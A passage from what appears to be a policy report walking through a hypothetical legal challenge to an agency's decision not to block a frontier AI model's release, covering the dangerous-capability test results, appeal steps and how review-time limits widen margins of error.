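|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer files its report and testing begins | Proposal |
| 10 | The evaluator reports little added risk | Proposal |
| 11 | The agency publishes a provisional decision not to intervene | Illustrative |
| 13 | The researcher objects | Illustrative |
| 15 | The developer answers | Illustrative |
| 17 | The agency rejects the objection with reasons | Law for a brief statement of grounds, if the request forms part of an agency proceeding; illustrative for full reasons |
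| 18 | The developer releases the model | Law (no approval needed) |
| 19 | The researcher appeals to an expert panel | Illustrative |
| 29 | The panel decides | Illustrative |

The developer answers that the rival model completes 8 of the same 20 tasks when it also has eight hours. The agency accepts this result but admits that 20 tasks are too few to rule out a serious difference. Its public decision gives both sets of results and explains why it relied more on the larger test. A confidential version describes the tasks, and the researcher can read it under a protective order.

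The panel repeats the eight-hour test with 150 tasks. Model R completes 60 and its rival 54, a lead of 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The panel lets the release stand but tells the agency to test again within 30 days. If the researcher had been right, a dangerous model would have been on sale for 11 days before the panel ruled. If the developer had published the weights, the panel could have done very little.

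Most of the researcher's steps are invented, unlike the developer's steps in the first case, which mostly come from a bill. Under existing law, a court would probably dismiss her case for lack of standing or because it could not review the agency's refusal to act. The FRONTIER Act lets a verifier refer a dangerous model to the Secretary. The researcher could send her results to the verifier, but the verifier would not have to respond. An employee with similar evidence would have little more help. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

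### What fails first when time is short

The law allows a hearing to be postponed, and a judge can rule on a stay within days, but the comparison between models is harder to speed up, and every later step depends on it. In the blocked case, the evaluator had to check 300 transcripts, 150 for each model. If it has four people who each check two transcripts an hour for eight hours a day, they can check 64 a day, so the full comparison takes nearly five days.

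| Time for checking | Tasks per model | Measured gain | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | 150 | 14 points | About 9 points either way |
| Two days | 64 | 14 points | About 14 points either way |
| One day | 32 | 14 points | About 20 points either way |

After one day, assuming the same success rates, the team could not tell whether Model R was any more dangerous than its rival. The Secretary could still write a clear order on time, but the reasons would rest on very little evidence, and the developer and the judge would have no better evidence to check them against. AI systems could read the transcripts much faster, but someone would have to check their work too.

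An agency could prepare for this by testing each major model when it goes on sale and keeping the results. With 150 results for the rival on file, the team could use its one day to run 64 tasks on Model R alone. The margin of error would fall from 20 points to about 13, enough to show that Model R was probably more dangerous than the rival. The stored results would have to come from the same tasks and tools, and the agency would need to repeat the tests whenever the rival model changed.
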